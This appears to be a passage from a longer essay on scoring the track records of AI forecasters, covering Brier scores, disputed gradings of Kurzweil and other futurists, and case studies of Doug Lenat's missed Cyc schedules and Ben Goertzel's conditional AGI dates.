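Here N is the number of questions and pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i. The outcome oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

The score for Good's 1965 forecast depends heavily on the probability assigned to it. No ultraintelligent machine existed by the end of 2000, so the outcome is 0. If "more probable than not" meant 51%, Good scores 0.26, about the same as a 50% forecast would. At 60% he scores 0.36, and at 95% he scores 0.90. Recording his forecast only as "2000" treats it as certain, which would give him a score of 1.

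The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they actually believe. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely and reports 60% can expect a score of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²). If they report 100% instead, they can expect a worse score of 0.40. Counting correct predictions doesn't create this incentive, because a prediction counts the same whether the forecaster barely believes it or is nearly certain.

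Slip and ratio require only a date, so they are usually the measures available for old announcements by project leaders. Counting how often outcomes fall within predicted ranges requires ranges and some idea of how confident the speaker was in them. The Brier score requires a probability, and if the grader has to supply it, the result may depend mostly on the grader. For example, a 2002 paper judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as being 90 to 95% confident and called them grossly overconfident. For the same forecasts and outcomes, their Brier score would be 0.45 at 90% confidence, which is much worse than a coin, and 0.25 at 50% confidence.

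### Seven per cent or eighty-six

In 1999 Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, with predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. People have since graded his forecasts several times, with widely different results.

| Grader | Material | Judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned | 108 predictions in one count, 147 in another | 102 (94%) and 127 (86%) |
| Nine volunteers for Armstrong and colleagues | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% of assessments |
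| Luu | A Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions | 7% |

The nine volunteers made 531 assessments, taking the statements in random order. They marked 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and could not classify the other 11%. The 42% figure combines the true and weakly true assessments. Counting only the true ones would give 27%, while counting both but excluding the unclassifiable ones would give 48%. The volunteers also counted a prediction for 2009 as true if it had come true by 2011.

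No way of adding up the volunteers' answers gives 7% or 86%, so the results must also depend on other choices, such as which predictions were scored. Luu checked the Wikipedia list cited in an article that credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, whereas the volunteers worked from one book.

Graders must also decide where each prediction begins and ends. A reader of Armstrong's post *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil and Armstrong had divided the text at different points. Suppose a paragraph makes three independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being right. A grader who scores the claims separately will mark about 70% of them right, while one who requires the whole paragraph to be right will pass it only about 34% of the time (0.7³). The same reader noted that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. Kurzweil could read such a sentence generously and a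 skeptic could read it strictly without either being dishonest.

Being right but early would be a poor excuse for many of Kurzweil's misses, given his own purposes. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports him saying he began studying rates of change because technology businesses often fail through bad timing, even when they build what they intended. His predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009, despite the extra ten years. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, volunteers marked 12% of the 2019 predictions true, 12% weakly true and 52% false.

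Luu graded other futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found nearly all of them poor. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, judged a different set of people more favourably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb found that about 44% of Asimov's predictions had come true, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's. Most of the predictions were made at least thirty years ahead.

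Those rates leave out predictions that Arb found ambiguous or nearly right. Counting these as misses would lower Asimov's rate to 35% and Clarke's to 40%. The effect is larger in small groups. Among Asimov's difficult technology predictions that had a definite date, five were right, one was wrong and four were ambiguous. His rate for this group is 83% if the ambiguous predictions are left out and 50% if they count as misses.

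Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. This is reasonable for judging whether the writers foresaw what was coming, but it would be a bad way to grade a project leader's schedule, because the date itself is in dispute.

Karnofsky also chose not to have Arb estimate how confident the writers were, because he wanted to know whether long-range predictions can be both interesting and right. Asimov's Brier score would be 0.56 if he was certain of everything he wrote, and 0.25 if he gave each prediction a 50% chance. Karnofsky's rating of "fine" describes the hit rate, so it would be the same in both cases. Luu wanted to find out which methods of prediction work, and he objected to futurists who kept using a method after it had failed. They could therefore agree about most individual predictions and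 still disagree about the futurists. Their readings of Kurzweil do conflict, though, because Karnofsky relied on the volunteer assessments and placed him somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", which is hard to reconcile with Luu's 7%.

The LessWrong post *Who’s track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?* describes early work on automating parts of Arb's method. A program could apply the same rule to everyone, which would make comparisons fairer, but a person would still have to choose the rule.

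### Compared with whom?

Karnofsky concedes that he has no clear numerical standard for a good hit rate. Getting half right could be impressive, or it could be no better than listing things that might happen and tossing a coin for each. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, but noted that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions, often by betting against other people's bad ones. His score therefore doesn't show that he would be better than Asimov at predicting what telephones will be like in fifty years.

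Arb tried to allow for this by rating difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to suggest it, but these ratings are opinions too. After Karnofsky had drafted his post, Arb lowered one of them to a 3, for Clarke's prediction that satellites would let people reach one another anywhere on Earth. Karnofsky still thinks it deserved a higher rating.

Giving several people the same questions avoids much of the problem. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to others, over enough questions to reduce the role of luck. Project leaders seldom answer the same questions as anyone else, so a scorer may have to compare their predictions with those of a simple rule instead.

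A rule that AI is always twenty years away, applied in the same four years as Good's predictions, gives 1979, 1982, 1985 and 1990, for an average slip of 42 years by 2026. Good's average is about 38, so he did slightly better than the rule. But a rule that always says fifty years has an average slip of only 12, and one that always says a hundred has no slip yet. Until AI arrives, the measure favors whoever names the latest date. It is therefore useful for comparing people who made similar predictions, but misleading for comparing an optimist with someone who expected nothing for a century.

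The Brier score has a related weakness when the questions are all about one rare event. Suppose a leader gives a 30% chance each January that AGI will arrive that year, and a skeptic always gives 2%. After nine years without AGI, the leader's average score is 0.09 and the skeptic's is 0.0004. If AGI arrives in the tenth year, the leader's average rises to 0.13 and the skeptic's to about 0.10. The skeptic still has the better (lower) score, although the leader gave the event fifteen times the probability in the year it happened. Predictions about milestones on the way to AGI are more informative, because there are more of them and some can be scored every year.

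### If AGI has already arrived

As of 2026, people disagree about whether some existing systems already count as AGI. This makes predictions about AGI hard to resolve, meaning it is hard to decide whether the predicted event happened.

A system might write software and prove theorems better than most professionals, yet cost more than a clerk for some routine work and be unable to operate an excavator. It might count as AGI under Armstrong and colleagues' definition, a machine capable of human-comparable cognitive performance. It would not fulfil Simon's 1960 prediction about any work a man can do, because it cannot operate an excavator. It would not be HLMI, because it costs more than a human for some work. Nor would it be Good's ultraintelligent machine, which must far surpass the cleverest person at everything. A grader should therefore apply each speaker's own definition. If the speaker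 gave none, the grader can score the prediction under both a strict and a loose definition and report both results.

The choice of definition makes little difference to the old failed predictions. If AGI arrived in 2026, as the loose definition implies, a forecast of 1978 was 48 years early. Under the strict definition, its error is still growing. The choice matters more for recent predictions. Under the loose definition, a prediction that AGI would not come before 2040 is already wrong, and a prediction that it would probably exist by 2037 is already right. Under the strict definition, neither can be scored yet. The definition could decide the whole track record of a laboratory head who has predicted AGI within the next few years, so that person should not choose it. A committed critic of the laboratories is not an ideal judge either.

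Agreeing on a test in advance helps only if passing it requires the ability people care about. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behavior. A test based on chess would have been passed in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, even though Deep Blue could only play chess.

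## Doug Lenat's schedules for Cyc, 1984 to 2023

Doug Lenat set two kinds of target for Cyc. The first was an amount of knowledge, such as a number of encyclopedia articles or facts, which anyone with access to the system could count. The second was the ability to learn more efficiently by reading than by having people type things in. Lenat cared about the amounts because he thought the ability would follow from them.

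Cyc stores everyday facts as statements in a formal language, and its programs draw conclusions from them. Many of these facts are ones nobody bothers to write down, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives the example "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A human reader sees at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. A machine can work this out only if someone tells it that people react only to events they know about, that news about famous people spreads, and that the two men were enemies.

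### Why Lenat thought machines needed common sense

Lenat came to this idea through two earlier programs. AM, which he wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis, searched for interesting ideas in mathematics. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding new ones. It reportedly rediscovered the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Then it began to produce trivia. Lenat could get it to produce interesting results again by adding rules, but only for a short time.

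Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet that won a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller. He won again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the rules. He credited himself with 60% of the first win and Eurisko with 40%, since he checked its results every morning and removed the bad ideas. Eurisko eventually stopped making discoveries too.

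Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they know so much about the world and can draw analogies from any part of it. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), he argued that most learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows, so a program that knows little must learn slowly. He told WIRED in an interview (*CYC-O*, 1994) that in about 1983 he had noticed that almost every branch of AI was blocked by the same problem, a lack of common sense.

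The failures of AM and Eurisko fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one: both programs may have done well only until they used up the ideas Lenat had built into them. Nobody had shown that adding common sense would keep such a program going. Cyc was the test of this, and Lenat gave dates for it before he had the result.

He often compared the plan to priming a pump. At first people would enter everything by hand. This would get easier as the store grew, because somebody adding panthers could copy the entry for lions and change the details. Eventually the system would have enough background to understand ordinary text, and could then enter most of the rest itself.

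One can put the plan in symbols. Let h be the cost of entering one fact by hand, and let r(N) be the cost of getting one from a text when the store already holds N facts, including the cost of correcting mistakes. Lenat's crossover is the point where

r(N) < h.

The crossover date depends on how fast people add facts and on how large N has to be. But r(N) may stop falling while it is still above h, in which case there would be no crossover and entering facts faster would not help.

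### The plan of 1985

MCC, the Austin research consortium where Lenat worked, supported Cyc for its first ten years. Lenat and colleagues planned to start with about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Between 1988 and 1993, a team of 10 to 50 people would add the other 99%, about 30,000 articles, mostly by copying and editing. The paper gives no deadline for the first 400, but the larger team couldn't start until they were finished, which implies 1988.

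Most of the articles were one paragraph long, and the plan allowed one person-day per paragraph. That makes about 30,000 working days, or 150 person-years at 200 days a year, which is the paper's estimate. Finishing in five or six years would take 25 to 30 people, well within the planned range.

The arithmetic was sound, but the risk was the assumption that a paragraph would take only a day. In autumn 1985 the average new article still required dozens of new entries about common sense. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after the first few thousand articles this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles. Otherwise, the team would spend most of its time on common sense.

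The paper sets unusually clear criteria for failure. If the project could not represent one article of each type after a few years' work, the whole project would need rethinking. If it did not at least come close to representing the full encyclopedia within about a decade, it would need "serious replanning".

Learning by reading has only a small part in this plan, as a way to finish some of the remaining articles if the work on language was going well. The paper does not list general intelligence among the milestones, so its date can't be used as the starting point for scoring Lenat on AGI.

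### How the dates moved

By 1989 Lenat's forecasts centered on the crossover, the point at which it would be cheaper to let the system learn mostly on its own and from online texts. In a machine learning journal article that year, he reported about half a million entries. He expected ten times as many by mid-1990, or about 5 million, and ten times more by the end of 1994, or about 50 million, with the crossover at roughly that point. He wrote that it "was and still is scheduled" for ten years after the project's start. He also offered "September 1, 1994" as a tongue-in-cheek answer to the question in his title, though the year was his actual schedule.

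The later statements come from a longer list of documents. Liu's *Cyc*, a history of the project published by April 2025, collects and summarizes these documents. Under the sourcing rules for a track record, these statements count as second-hand until someone checks each original.

In a midterm report published in 1990, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha said that Cyc was on schedule for about 1995. Around the same time they said it held about a million assertions, or individual statements. If an assertion is roughly the same as an entry, this was a fifth of what Lenat had expected by mid-1990. The shortfall might have looked temporary, because a large rewrite in a new formal language undid some of the earlier work around then.

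In a 1995 progress report in *Communications of the ACM*, Lenat still gave a figure of about a million assertions, now in the new language. He expected Cyc to begin learning by reading and making its own discoveries within ten years. The same year he wrote in *Scientific American* that the goal of general artificial intelligence was "in sight". Press articles from 1997 and 1998 reported that he expected a "generally intelligent artifact" by 2020 or 2025.

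By 2001 Lenat was running a company, Cycorp, and wanted members of the public to add knowledge to Cyc over the internet. Cyc held about 1.5 million assertions at the time. Lenat told reporters that the public would enter 10 million assertions in 2002, and that Cyc would hold 100 million by 2007, about as much as a typical person knows. He said that by 2011 it would have learned everything that humanity knows, and that after that it could learn more only by running experiments.

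Lenat was sometimes more cautious. In 2005 *MIT Technology Review* reported that it could easily take another two decades before countless programs were built on a much larger Cyc. The abstract of his 2006 talk, *Computers versus Common Sense*, contains no dated prediction, though the talk itself might.

In a 2015 lecture, Lenat said the pump was 95% primed, with about 15 million assertions in Cyc. He said in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) that part of the reason for selling Cyc more widely was "the doneness of Cyc", meaning that most of what remained to be added belonged to specialized fields such as finance or cancer medicine.

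Lenat's last papers describe a different system from the one he had scheduled for 1994. One of them, from 2022, is titled *Creating a 30-Million-Rule System*. In 2023 he and Gary Marcus wrote that people still checked every statement by hand before it went into the knowledge base.

### Scoring the dates

The table measures schedule slip up to 2023, when Lenat died and that last paper came out. It treats entries, assertions and rules as the same unit, though they are only roughly equivalent.

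| Year said | Announced result | Due | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 400 encyclopedia articles entered | 1988 (implied) | Plan changed | Not scored |
| 1985 | About 30,000 articles entered | 1993 | Plan changed | Not scored |
| 1989 | About 5 million entries | Mid-1990 | Reached between 2001 and 2015 | 11 to 25 years |
| 1989 | About 50 million entries | End of 1994 | About 30 million by 2022 | At least 28 years |
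| 1989 and 1990 | Learning mostly by reading | 1994 or 1995 | Not reached | At least 28 years |
| 1995 | Learning by reading and discovery | 2005 | Not reached | At least 18 years |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions | 2007 | About 30 million by 2022 | At least 16 years |
| 2001 | Everything humanity knows | 2011 | Not reached | At least 12 years |
| 1997 and 1998 | A generally intelligent artifact | 2020 or 2025 | Depends on whose machine he meant | Not scored |

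Lenat missed every date that can be scored, and none of the misses was close. But the misses are not independent. He expected Cyc's knowledge base to grow quickly because adding to it would become easier, and he expected Cyc to be able to read once the knowledge base was large enough. If adding to it did not become easier, most of the predictions in the table had to fail.

Lenat's 1995 prediction probably counts against him most. In 1984 nobody had tried anything like Cyc, so a large error would have been easy to forgive. By 1995 he had ten years of experience and a missed deadline, and he still allowed only another ten years. The usual excuse, lack of money, doesn't do much to explain the original missed date, because MCC had paid for the full decade. It is a better excuse for the later dates, since Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding moved Cyc in the direction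 it needed to go, because customers were paying for their own projects.

In 1984 Lenat expected the crossover in 1994, and in 1990 he still expected it in 1994 or 1995, so checking whether the date had slipped would have given no warning in those years. The size of the knowledge base was a better guide, because it held a million assertions in 1990 and he had forecast 5 million the year before. This is a reason to record a project's smaller targets as well as its best-known one.

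### The knowledge base, reading and general intelligence

Lenat promised a large store of common sense and built one, though it was later and smaller than he had predicted. People have paid to use it. At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc helped turn doctors' questions about heart surgery into database searches. In 2019 Lenat said that this project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used in answering were already in the system. If so, knowledge that people had entered with no particular customer in mind was useful to one. But the 95% figure comes from Lenat, and it doesn't show that a simpler system would have done worse.

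Lenat did not deliver learning by reading, though Cyc's programs could handle some text long before 2023. Guha and Lenat reported in 1994 that their grammar component could parse about 75% of the sentences in news stories from a typical issue of *USA Today*. In a 2006 paper, a team at Cycorp described a system that found new facts in text, and human reviewers judged about half of the sentences it produced to be correct. The two percentages measure different tasks, so they don't show a decline. If half of the new sentences are wrong, somebody has to check them all, and reading saves money only if checking a sentence costs much less than writing one.

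Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. That is a real improvement, but the cost should have fallen much further if the system had passed the crossover. The pump may not have caused the drop at all, because many of the later assertions were for particular customers, and copying out a bank's written rules is easier than working out what everyone knows about fruit.

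Lenat's claim in 2016 that Cyc was largely done makes this failure more informative. Until then he could say the crossover had not come because the knowledge base was too small, but once he had called it nearly complete, its size could no longer be the main obstacle. In 1989 he had named missing common sense as one of the things holding back work on the meaning of language. By 2023 Cyc had that common sense, by his own account, yet he and Marcus said the remaining difficulty was translating English into Cyc's formal language.

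Lenat's estimates of how many assertions Cyc needed kept changing. In 1989 he expected the crossover at around 50 million entries, in 1991 *Scientific American* reported a figure of about 10 million facts, and in 2015 he thought 15 million was nearly enough. These estimates don't rule out the defense that 15 or 30 million assertions were too few, but because the threshold moved so much, no number of assertions would have proved him wrong.

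General intelligence is the hardest of the three to score because Lenat attached few dates to it. His late-1990s prediction of general intelligence by 2020 or 2025 was wrong if he meant Cyc. If he meant any machine, whether he was right depends on whether any of today's systems counts as AGI. On a loose definition he might have been about right, although the qualifying system would be a neural network trained on text, an approach he dismissed for decades.

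He would be right in that case, but his argument about method would have failed. In 1989 he saw two ways to give a machine enough knowledge to learn as people do: build something like an infant and raise it in the real world for years, or enter the knowledge by hand. Language models got their knowledge from text, without either method. Lenat never accepted that they really understood what they wrote, but he and Marcus judged that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were often better than Cyc at handling ordinary language.

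### 150 person-years and 2,000

Liu puts the total effort at about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The 150 person-years in the 1985 plan covers different things, so the thirteenfold difference does not measure how far the project overran.

The estimate of 150 person-years covered only the people who would enter the last 99% of the articles. It left out the researchers, the software, the first 400 articles, and the half of the common-sense knowledge that the researchers meant to enter themselves at a much slower pace. The 2,000 person-years cover nearly forty years, during which the company also wrote more than a thousand specialized reasoning programs and worked on customers' projects.

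The job also changed. By 1990 Lenat and Guha had decided to go "from the black to the white", which meant entering what an encyclopedia leaves out because every reader knows it, instead of the text itself, the black ink on the page. The 1985 plan had included this unstated knowledge too, but Lenat's team expected most of it to turn up while they worked on the first few hundred articles, after which adding an article was supposed to be routine.

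The team stopped trying to enter the 30,000 articles, so we can't know how many person-years they would have taken. A fairer comparison is with the million assertions in the new language, which took about 100 person-years to enter, according to the 1995 progress report. So in its first decade the project used labor on roughly the scale Lenat had planned. His estimate of the effort may have been reasonable for a decade's work, but he was wrong about what that work would achieve.

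### What outsiders could test

In 1994 Vaughan Pratt of Stanford wrote a report on Cyc, one of the few early accounts from outside the project. It includes an example of English translated into Cyc's language, "A girl is on a white lounge chair." Cyc's developers were then demonstrating a program that searched for pictures by meaning, so that a request for an adventurous man, for example, would bring up a rock climber. This is a good demonstration of common sense, since a caption about climbing need not mention adventure. But the sentence about the girl is very simple, and a successful demonstration is little evidence of how often the search would fail on untested pictures.

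Later evidence is hardly better. Ernest Davis and Marcus, both sympathetic to Cyc's general approach, wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what the system could and could not do. Some organizations had tested it but kept the results private. The following year, Davis suggested that Cycorp could pick its own task and show that Cyc did it well, which would be better than nothing.

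A public test based on Winograd schemas suited Lenat's argument. A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which one changed word alters what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't help, so a reader has to know something about councils and protests. Lenat often recommended this kind of test, but Liu found no published score for Cyc.

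Even an interested expert could have trouble getting access to Cyc. The software developer Stephen Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), calls it "a magnificent experiment" and says he never managed to use it. Cycorp released a small part of Cyc's knowledge base as OpenCyc, which it withdrew in 2017, but a poor result from that part would not have shown much about the whole.

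This secrecy limits what a scorer can conclude in either direction. It is clear enough that Lenat missed his dates, because his last paper shows that people were still checking every statement by hand. It is harder to judge how much common sense Cyc had acquired by then, because most of the evidence comes from the company that was selling it.

### Did Lenat expect to succeed?

Lenat may have meant that if Cyc worked at all, it would work by 1994. I. J. Good attached the same kind of condition to his 1959 estimate. Missing the date is less embarrassing if Lenat thought the project would probably fail.

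In 1985, Lenat and his colleagues called their central assumption "at once an extremely humble and an extremely brash hypothesis". They warned that some of their ideas might fail and wrote that products would follow in the later 1990s "if the project is a success". But their section on feasibility gives no probability, so a reader could not tell whether they thought success was unlikely or close to certain.

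In the 1989 article, by contrast, Lenat wrote that the project had already dealt with its main difficulties. He "fully" expected Cyc to cause a great revival in machine learning, and expected his colleagues to accept him as a learning researcher again in the late 1990s. He attached no condition to the crossover, and someone reading only this article would have thought he was confident.

Lenat reportedly gave Cyc a 2 to 10% chance of changing the world. The date and original wording of the remark still need to be traced, because both affect what it shows about his schedules. If he said it in 1984, his early dates were for a project that he privately considered a long shot. If he said it after 1994, it may only show that missing the deadline had made him more modest, and it would not be evidence of what he believed when he set the dates.

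Even an early version of the remark would not show that Lenat doubted his schedule, because changing the world is a bigger achievement than reaching the crossover to learning by reading. Suppose he gave Cyc a 50% chance of reaching the crossover by the end of 1994, and a 20% chance of changing the world if it did. The chance of both would be 10%, which fits the remark.

The 1994 date counts more heavily against Lenat the surer he was of it. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a failed prediction is 0.81 if he was 90% sure of it, 0.25 if he was 50% sure, and 0.01 if he was 10% sure. Lenat may privately have been only about 10% sure, but his published words in 1989 suggest a confidence closer to 90%, and other researchers had to rely on what he published.

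## Ben Goertzel's schedules, from Webmind to Hyperon

Ben Goertzel's record is harder to score than Lenat's. He has led work on four AI systems since 1997, and most of the dates he predicted came with a condition, usually that someone would fund the work. Some dates were for his own system, and others were for the first AGI built by anyone.

### Four systems and a marketplace

Goertzel has a doctorate in mathematics and taught at several universities before he went into business. He thought of a mind as many small agents that recognize patterns in one another and create new agents from those patterns. A program he wrote on this principle in 1994 accomplished little before it ran out of memory. In 1997 he began another system, which would run on many connected computers, and founded the company that became Webmind. Over the next three years his team added modules for reasoning, language and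 learning by simulated evolution. They planned to teach the system the way people teach a baby. For example, it would understand moving house by analogy with moving files from one directory to another. The company ran out of money and closed on 2 April 2001.

Novamente began the same year with some of the same programmers, many of them in Brazil. Its AI controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated 3D world, where a human teacher used another figure to try to teach the AI things such as playing fetch. Parts of the software went into consulting projects for customers such as the US National Institutes of Health. OpenCog, an open-source project that Goertzel started in 2008, used a modified version of the overall design. Its main idea is that several methods of learning and reasoning should work on one shared store of knowledge, so that one method can help when another gets stuck. Goertzel calls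 this cognitive synergy.

In 2017 he co-founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace where AI programs can sell services to people and to each other. That December it raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. SingularityNET supports OpenCog Hyperon, a rewrite of OpenCog from the ground up. An early version of Hyperon came out in 2024, and Hyperon has not reached human-level AGI.

### Webmind's dates

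The earliest date comes second-hand from a 2008 blog post, *webmind is terrible thing to waste*, which quotes Goertzel as promising that a prototype would be on his website for the public to see in mid-1997. He began programming that April, so he had probably written something by the summer. The original announcement still needs to be traced, as does any evidence that the public saw a prototype.

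A week after the company closed, Goertzel published an unusually frank essay, *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), in which he admitted that machine intelligence had taken longer than he first projected. He didn't give the original projection, but he wrote that the company would have done well if the team had kept to its plan and had a program capable of human-level conversation "after a year of work, in early 1999". He therefore seems to have expected the work to take about a year. This is his recollection, not an announced date, so it shouldn't be scored. It is fairly credible, though, because it makes him look worse.

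The team twice believed it was nearly done. In 1999 the modules were starting to work together, and Goertzel remembered the mood as "Real intelligence was just around the corner!" Then the programmers found that the core of the system couldn't support all the modules, and they spent that autumn and part of 2000 rewriting it. By the end of 2000 they had again written nearly all the code. The version they finished a few weeks later was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach, and it had hundreds of settings that affected one another. In April 2001 Goertzel described the technology as three-quarters complete.

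Goertzel's most definite dates come from just before and just after Webmind's closure. In the manuscript *Digital Intuition*, Goertzel, Wang and colleagues estimated in March 2001 that within one to three years they would have a program that could hold highly intelligent conversations in English about its own discoveries. They expected a version that could improve its own source code one to three years after that. Goertzel called these "very gutsy claims" and acknowledged that similar ones had gone unfulfilled throughout the history of AI. A few paragraphs later, he misstated the first estimate as one to four years.

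The estimate had no stated condition, although it assumed that his team of about 45 would stay employed. In *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001), an article he wrote in April, he made funding a condition. If his team secured it, he expected to complete the first version in 18 to 24 months and a version that could rewrite its own code in another couple of years. The 18-to-24-month range was narrower than the earlier one, even though the company had since collapsed and much of the staff was working unpaid.

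### Ten years from 2006

Goertzel's best-known date comes from a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer foresee what happens next, and a positive one would be good for humanity. Sources disagree about whether he first gave the talk in 2006 or 2007, so the ten years ended in either 2016 or 2017.

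The evidence favors 2006 as the date of the talk. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from that year's Singularity Summit that Goertzel dated the talk to 2006 and said he had seven years left, which gives a target of 2016. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* shows that his 2007 talk was called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try", which also gives 2016.

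The occasion was probably TransVision 2006, a conference in Helsinki on 17 to 19 August. Goertzel is not in the conference's *Speaker abstracts*, but he could have sent a video. The confusion may have come from relying on the recordings that are easiest to find, those listed on Goertzel's website, which go back only to February 2007.

The condition matters more than the year. *The New Atlantis* noted that it was ten years "if we really tried", by which Goertzel meant that society would have to make the goal a priority. The titles were playful, and it may be unfair to hold him to the arithmetic, but he himself counted down to nine years in 2007 and seven in 2009, treating 2016 as a fixed date. That undercuts the natural defense that the ten years never began because society didn't make the goal a priority, since he should then still have had ten years left both times.

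### Three dates in one talk

In another talk around the same time, Goertzel (2007) gave timelines for three routes to AGI. He began by saying that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and that even Microsoft couldn't tell how long the next version of Windows would take. He said that copying how the human brain works would take until around 2040. Ordinary computer science could quite possibly produce powerful AGI by 2020, he said, if there was a concerted effort to fund it. He said he had reasons for choosing 2020 but no time to explain them, and added, "Twenty, twenty has a nice ring to it, doesn't it?" He thought his own Novamente could get there in five years if it had enough funding and everything went right.

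Goertzel said only that Novamente could achieve AGI eight years before he expected the field to succeed. The two forecasts can be consistent, since a person can think there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2012 and a 60% chance by 2020. But he gave neither figure, and a potential investor might have heard something more like a promise.

He also gave a smaller target, which would have been more useful for scoring his predictions. He thought that, with a bit more funding, Novamente was about a year from a fully functional artificial infant in the simulated world. He estimated the remaining work at seven to ten person-years, and the project had three full-time people, so "a bit more funding" meant enough to at least double the staff.

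### The dates in one table

The target dates for OpenCog are close together. A roadmap on the project's website listed "Full-On Human Level AGI" for 2019 to 2021. In his *AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal* of December 2013, Goertzel (2013) aimed to build human-level thinking machines within eight years, or by 2021. The available copy comes from files that the US Justice Department released, and it has the name of a foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein at the top. The proposal was an appeal for funding, so Goertzel had the usual incentive to name an early year.

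In the table, "own" means that the date was for a system Goertzel was building, and "field" means that it was for anyone.

| Said | Announced result | For | Stated condition | Due | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-1997 | Public prototype of Webmind | Own | None quoted | Mid-1997 | Not scored |
| March 2001 | Intelligent conversation in English | Own | None | 2002 to 2004 | Missed |
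| March 2001 | Version that improves its own code | Own | None | 2003 to 2007 | Missed |
| April 2001 | First complete version of Webmind's AI | Own | Funding | Late 2002 to spring 2003 | Missed |
| April 2001 | Version that rewrites its own code | Own | Funding | About 2005 | Missed |
| 2006, 2007 and 2009 | Positive singularity | Field | "If we really, really try" | 2016 | Missed |
| 2007 | Artificial infant | Own | A bit more funding | About 2008 | Not scored |
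| 2007 | AGI from Novamente | Own | Enough funding, and everything going right | About 2012 | Missed |
| 2007 | AGI by computer science | Field | Concerted funding | 2020 | Missed |
| 2007 | AGI by copying the brain | Field | None | About 2040 | Not due |
| Undated roadmap | Human-level AGI from OpenCog | Own | None in the milestone | 2019 to 2021 | Missed |
| 2013 | Human-level thinking machines | Own | The funding requested | 2021 | Missed |
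| 2020 | Human-level AGI | Field | Money and computing infrastructure | 2025 to 2040 | Open |
| 2023 | AGI | Field | None in the title | 2028 | Not due |
| Between 2024 and 2026 | Human-level AGI | Field | None | 2027 to 2031 | Not due |

The artificial infant isn't scored because Goertzel didn't say what would count as fully functional. He was showing virtual pets at the 2009 summit, which suggests some progress, but playing fetch is still some way short of what a child can do.

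### Two ways to score it

Nine of the dates have passed and can be scored. If we count the six that had stated conditions, Goertzel missed all nine. If we exclude them, he missed all three that remain, two from the March 2001 manuscript and one from the OpenCog roadmap. A stricter or looser definition of AGI doesn't change these results, because hardly anyone believes that AGI existed by 2021.

His success rate is zero under both rules, but the rules leave very different amounts of evidence. If each date had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of missing nine in a row would be about 0.2%, while the chance of missing three would be 12.5%. Bad luck could therefore plausibly explain three misses, but it would be very hard to blame for nine.

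The dates aren't independent, however. If Webmind missed its first date in 2001, it could hardly meet the later ones, so all four dates from that year are better treated as one. The two OpenCog dates also look like a single plan. That leaves five separate misses if conditional dates count, with a probability of about 3%, and two if they don't, with a probability of 25%. The 50% chance of missing each date is invented, but leaving out the conditional dates would weaken the evidence even if the chance were different. Most of the evidence that Goertzel is a bad forecaster comes from predictions he could say were conditional.

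A sympathetic grader could also count unstated conditions. The March 2001 estimate assumed a working company, and the OpenCog roadmap presumably assumed that somebody would pay the programmers. By that standard, no prediction in the table has failed, but Goertzel would have named years for AGI for two decades without making a prediction that could be wrong by 2021. The condition of "enough funding" has no amount or deadline, whereas I. J. Good's condition had a deadline of a century.

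The funding condition of April 2001 clearly wasn't met, since Goertzel described Novamente in 2007 as a spare-time project that had only just acquired full-time staff. It would be harsh to count the two dates that depended on it as ordinary misses. The condition on Novamente's five-year forecast, that "everything went right", probably failed for the same reason, but it is loose enough to excuse almost any outcome.

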